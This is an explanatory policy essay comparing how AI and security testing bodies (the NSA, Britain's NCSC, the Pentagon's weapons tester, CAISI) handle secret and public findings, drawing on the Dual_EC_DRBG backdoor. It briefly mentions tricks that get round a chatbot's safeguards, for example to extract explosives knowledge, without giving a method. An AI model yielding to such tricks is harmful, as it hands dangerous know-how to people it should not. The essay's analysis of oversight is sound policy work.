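
A hidden flaw in a popular product endangers the systems the NSA protects and also helps the agency read other people's messages. This conflict became a public scandal because of a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

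Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In the 2000s, NIST and the NSA wrote a standard for generating random numbers. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), a presentation by a NIST cryptographer, explains that each agency contributed two algorithms, and that Dual_EC_DRBG was one of the NSA's.

The algorithm uses two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and does two things at each step:

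- It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as random output.
- It multiplies P by s and uses the result as its next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can recover sQ from one output by guessing the missing digits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts in the smallest version. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. They now have the generator's next secret number, so they can predict everything it produces afterwards.

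Cryptographers warned of this possible backdoor while the standard was still a draft. They also noticed that the output was slightly biased because the generator held back too few digits. Holding back enough digits to remove the bias would also have made the backdoor impractical. Instead, the drafters added an optional method for choosing new points, which Kelsey thinks nobody used. NIST still recommended the original points and validated only products that included them.

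*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, describes how NIST later explained these decisions to a panel of outside experts. NIST said that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm and that it had thought a backdoor was unlikely. It conceded that it had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. According to Kelsey, NIST also lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it.

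In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported on internal NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The memos indicated that the NSA had worked to become the standard's sole editor, according to *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived history of the algorithm. The newspaper concluded that the standard contained an NSA backdoor. NIST replied that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". In 2015, Kelsey still called the backdoor an allegation. By then, more than 50 validated cryptographic products had included the algorithm, and some versions of a widely used software library from the security company RSA had used it by default.

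### What NIST changed to regain trust

NIST told people to stop using the algorithm and removed it from a revised draft in April 2014. It also asked its advisory committee to investigate. The committee's expert panel included Ron Rivest, who co-invented RSA encryption, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf.

The investigation also depended on the NSA. NIST could not give the panel its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it, and NIST said this process was out of its control. Nobody from the NSA came to the panel's main meeting. NIST's own records were also poor, and Kelsey says staff often had trouble finding old drafts, meeting minutes and internal analyses.

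The committee concluded that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". In its response, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also put another $6 million into cryptography and set up an appeals process for people who thought NIST had broken its own rules. NSA employees who helped write a standard would now be listed as authors. Some had previously appeared only in the acknowledgements, so readers couldn't easily tell that the NSA had been involved. NSA algorithms would have to go through public review.

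Kelsey thought these changes might help but were mostly "not enough" to prevent a repeat. He put more hope in hiring cryptographers, changing NIST's culture and dealing with the NSA very differently.

The scandal is evidence against combining both missions in one agency, since few people outside the NSA can now fully trust its security advice. A similar agency that tested chatbots for the public would face the same suspicion. If it found a flaw that exposed users' conversations, its consumer staff would want to announce it, but its spies might want to use it.

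The scandal also shows that separating two agencies isn't enough. NIST was a public agency and issued the standard under its own name, but it couldn't judge what the NSA gave it. CAISI could repeat the mistake if it published a finding that rested on a secret NSA test its own staff couldn't assess.

### A public arm inside a secret agency

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises businesses and the public on computer security. Because it is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency, its staff have access to secret knowledge about attacks and can turn some of it into public warnings. But the public has to trust a body whose parent organisation exploits the same kinds of flaws the NCSC warns about.

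GCHQ manages this conflict through its Equities Process, which it first published in November 2018. When announcing it, the NCSC admitted that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". GCHQ starts by assuming that disclosing a flaw, so that the maker can fix it, is in the national interest. To keep a flaw secret, it needs "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process*, a page by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the intelligence agencies' use of their powers.

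IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes three groups that take part in these decisions. The first is a technical panel of specialists from across the intelligence agencies. A senior NCSC official usually chairs the second, the Equity Board, which includes other government departments when necessary. The NCSC's chief executive leads the third, which checks that the process is working and can take on difficult cases. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

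Officials whose main job is to protect the public therefore lead the discussion, and the spies have to make the case for secrecy. This is much more definite than UK AISI's publication policy. An AI institute could adopt the same presumption and the annual review. A method for getting around a chatbot's safeguards might need to be kept secret one year and be harmless the next, after the company had fixed the fault.

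SecurityWeek notes that the NCSC also excludes from the Equities Process flaws that outsiders report to it. Without this rule, a researcher who reported a flaw to get it fixed might be giving GCHQ a new way to spy.

The main objection is that nearly everyone who makes the decisions works for the intelligence agencies. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord praised GCHQ for publishing the process but wanted representatives of industry and non-governmental organisations to take part. The NCSC officials who chair the meetings also work for GCHQ, so the arrangement depends heavily on the outside inspector.

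IPCO began inspecting the process because GCHQ's director asked it to, and gained a legal basis for this work only in December 2022. On its first two visits, in 2019, it saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws, but it questioned how well GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept secret. An AI institute could similarly have a good reason for withholding each of 30 results and still leave the public badly informed about AI as a whole.

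The public can't easily check the inspector either. A recent change to the law gave IPCO's material an absolute exemption from freedom of information requests, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024*. The commissioner still intends to be as open as security allows.

### One tester with a public and a classified report

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the military buys them in large numbers. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office reports directly to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

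If the office's annual report is classified or otherwise restricted, the office must by law give Congress an unclassified version at the same time. Another law requires the Pentagon to put its mandatory reports to Congress online. The same experts can therefore write both versions, and members of Congress with access to the classified one can judge whether the public one is fair. A similar arrangement would give an AI institute someone to compare a reassuring public statement with the secret results.

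The office published its most recent public report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), in March 2026. On 30 July it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog. A month later, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) confirmed that readers now needed a Defense Department access card to open the collection.

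POGO found that many of the report files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, for anyone who knew their exact addresses. It collected the reports in its own public archive.

A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a modern version of the argument that harmless facts can add up to a secret. The argument has some merit for future reports, because AI makes it much easier to search thousands of pages for connections. It is a poor reason to remove old reports, since any serious adversary has had years to download them. The office could also have put sensitive details in the classified version, as the law provides.

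Congress had given the office a legal duty to report, but the Defense Secretary controlled its staff, budget and website. In May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to remove any functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The auditors found that the order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, the list of weapons it oversaw from 265 to 173, and its budget by almost 80%, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

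Some weapons left the list because their programmes had merged or ended, not because of the staff cuts, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) points out. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, or kinds of weapon they knew little about. They also lost access to some secure workspaces, which made secret work harder.

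After the cuts, Congress passed a law requiring the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross say the Pentagon hasn't complied. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer their questions by 26 August. Five days after that deadline, Defense News reported that the access-card rule was still in force.

A legal duty to publish is therefore weaker than it looks when the official who wants secrecy runs the testing body. It still has two advantages over CAISI's discretion over whether to publish. Outsiders can keep copies of a published report, and when an official removes it, critics can point to the law he appears to have broken. The halt to CAISI's reports in June 2026 broke no comparable law.

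### Separate bodies and the proposals of 2026

The United States is now close to the fourth arrangement. The NSA runs a classified benchmark, and CAISI does unclassified tests. Several proposals would change how the two sides work.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed a check on the agency. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the proposal, argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch the NSA's mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are nonprofits that do long-term research for the government. Government agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision.

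The plan has practical advantages. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, so that outsiders could see whether a company had qualified on its merits.

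But the assessors would depend on the Defense Department instead. One of the proposed centres belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supported the Pentagon's weapons testers until Hegseth's order of May 2025 ended that work. The testers then lost access to the institute's central collection of test data for about two months. An assessor that the department can dismiss so quickly may hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of the department. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the assessors' funding for several years and letting them report to it directly.

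A second proposal would create licensed private auditors. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), each developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI's director. The auditor would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its plans for managing catastrophic risks were good enough. Under the draft, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in certain ways, such as through a weapon or cyberattack.

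This would give auditors a right of access that CAISI lacks, because large developers would be required to have an auditor. But each developer would choose its own auditor and could switch after a harsh report. CAISI could limit this by refusing to license lenient auditors. Transformer reports that developers also wouldn't have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The audits would do little for consumers because they would address catastrophic risks, and a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad advice about refunds doesn't pose one. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that many observers expected the June version of the draft to fail.

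A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has advanced further. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for it in June 2026. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Supporters hope this would protect the center from a hostile administration. The bill's text, in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would do little to protect the center's publications.

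Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. Information from a developer couldn't be made public without the developer's consent, and would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The bill doesn't specify whether a score that CAISI produces using a developer's access counts as the developer's information. A company could argue that it does, and so claim a veto over publishing its own bad results.

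The bill would also allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move CAISI from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer describes the bill as calling for this study, but the committee's text does not require it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State departments instead, partly because Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

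Moving CAISI to the Energy Department could improve its tests for weapons risks, because the department has national security expertise and supercomputers. The move would probably make public consumer testing harder. Other teams at NIST publish named scores from tests on secret data, whereas many of CAISI's colleagues at the Energy Department would do classified work. Making CAISI an independent agency within Commerce would avoid that problem, but the Commerce Secretary would still be in charge of it.

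The table compares the arrangements with a consumer association, which has no secret mission.

| Arrangement | Who can block publication | Who controls money and access | Who can check withheld work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency with both missions (NSA) | The agency and its superiors | Government funds it; the agency controls its own secrets | Cleared officials and members of Congress |
| Public arm of a secret agency (NCSC) | GCHQ, through a board usually led by the NCSC | GCHQ, as the parent organisation | IPCO |
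| One tester with two reports (DOT&E) | The Defense Secretary in practice, despite the law | The Defense Secretary, with money from Congress | Cleared members of Congress and government auditors |
| Separate public tester (CAISI) | Its superiors and the White House; developers, over their secrets | Congress and the Commerce Department for money; developers for access | No regular outside reviewer |
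| Consumer association | Nobody outside it, except a court | Its members or donors; it buys the products | Anyone who repeats the test |

The British arrangement for software flaws has the strongest check on withheld work, because a specialist watchdog has a legal mandate to inspect that work. The Pentagon arrangement has the clearest duty to publish. Neither protects the tester's funding from people who may want a result kept secret.

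### The case for a single body

The best argument for one body is that few people can test advanced AI well, and governments struggle to afford them. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. A government loan for modernising technology brought its funding to about $15 million. UK AISI had nearly six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's calculations. This helps explain how it could study hacking and emotional reliance at the same time.

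The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who introduced the bill, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. Two competing institutes on CAISI's present budget might both be too small to do good work. Dual_EC_DRBG shows what can happen when a public body lacks its own experts.

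A single body would also need only one access agreement with each developer. Its staff could use the same software and statistical methods for both kinds of test, and might notice connections that separate teams would miss. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice could discover a trick that also gets it to share what it knows about explosives.

These arguments are strongest for tests of safeguards and weaker for most consumer tests, which don't need the scarcest experts. In the refund example, asking five chatbots 200 questions five times each would produce 5,000 answers. If two markers each spent a minute on every answer, the marking would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks' work for one person. The work requires a lawyer and careful markers, but no expertise in attacking infrastructure such as power stations.

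The access agreement is also less useful than it seems, because a consumer tester needs the version that customers use, with its normal safeguards. Early access to that version would still help, because the tester could find faults before release, but the tester would then have to stay on good terms with the company.

Separate bodies can also share methods without sharing a boss, since anyone can already use UK AISI's free testing software.

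### The case for separation

A consumer tester that does no secret work has few acceptable excuses for withholding bad results, so it is under more pressure to publish them. If the security testers work in a separate institution, they also don't lose access to a company's next model because of a dispute over a consumer score.

Competing priorities are another reason to separate the two kinds of testing. When a new model appears to be good at cyberattacks, a combined institute will probably move its best people to that problem, and its director would have trouble defending any other decision. A study of bad medical advice from chatbots is easier to postpone, even though more people may rely on that advice than would ever be harmed by a cyberattack. A separate body with its own budget wouldn't have to choose between them.

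A public tester can lack independence even when a separate institution does the secret testing. Officials reportedly stopped CAISI's public reports even though the NSA had its own benchmark. If the same minister appoints both directors and can move money between the two institutions, the public may gain little from separating them.

Separating the two could also make secret testing worse. Without colleagues who regularly publish, security testers may grow used to withholding everything, including harmless scores. An outside inspector would then matter more, because the consumer tester would no longer have staff who knew what the secret tests had found.

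Separate bodies would also need to exchange some results. A consumer tester that found instructions for a nerve agent would have to pass them to the security testers and keep them out of its public report. If the security testers found a dangerous fault in a chatbot that had scored well in the consumer test, they would need a way to warn the consumer tester before it recommended the product, even if they couldn't fully explain the fault. The security testers could promise not to use or suppress anything beyond the specific dangerous material they receive, a safeguard suggested by the NCSC's rule for flaws reported by outsiders.
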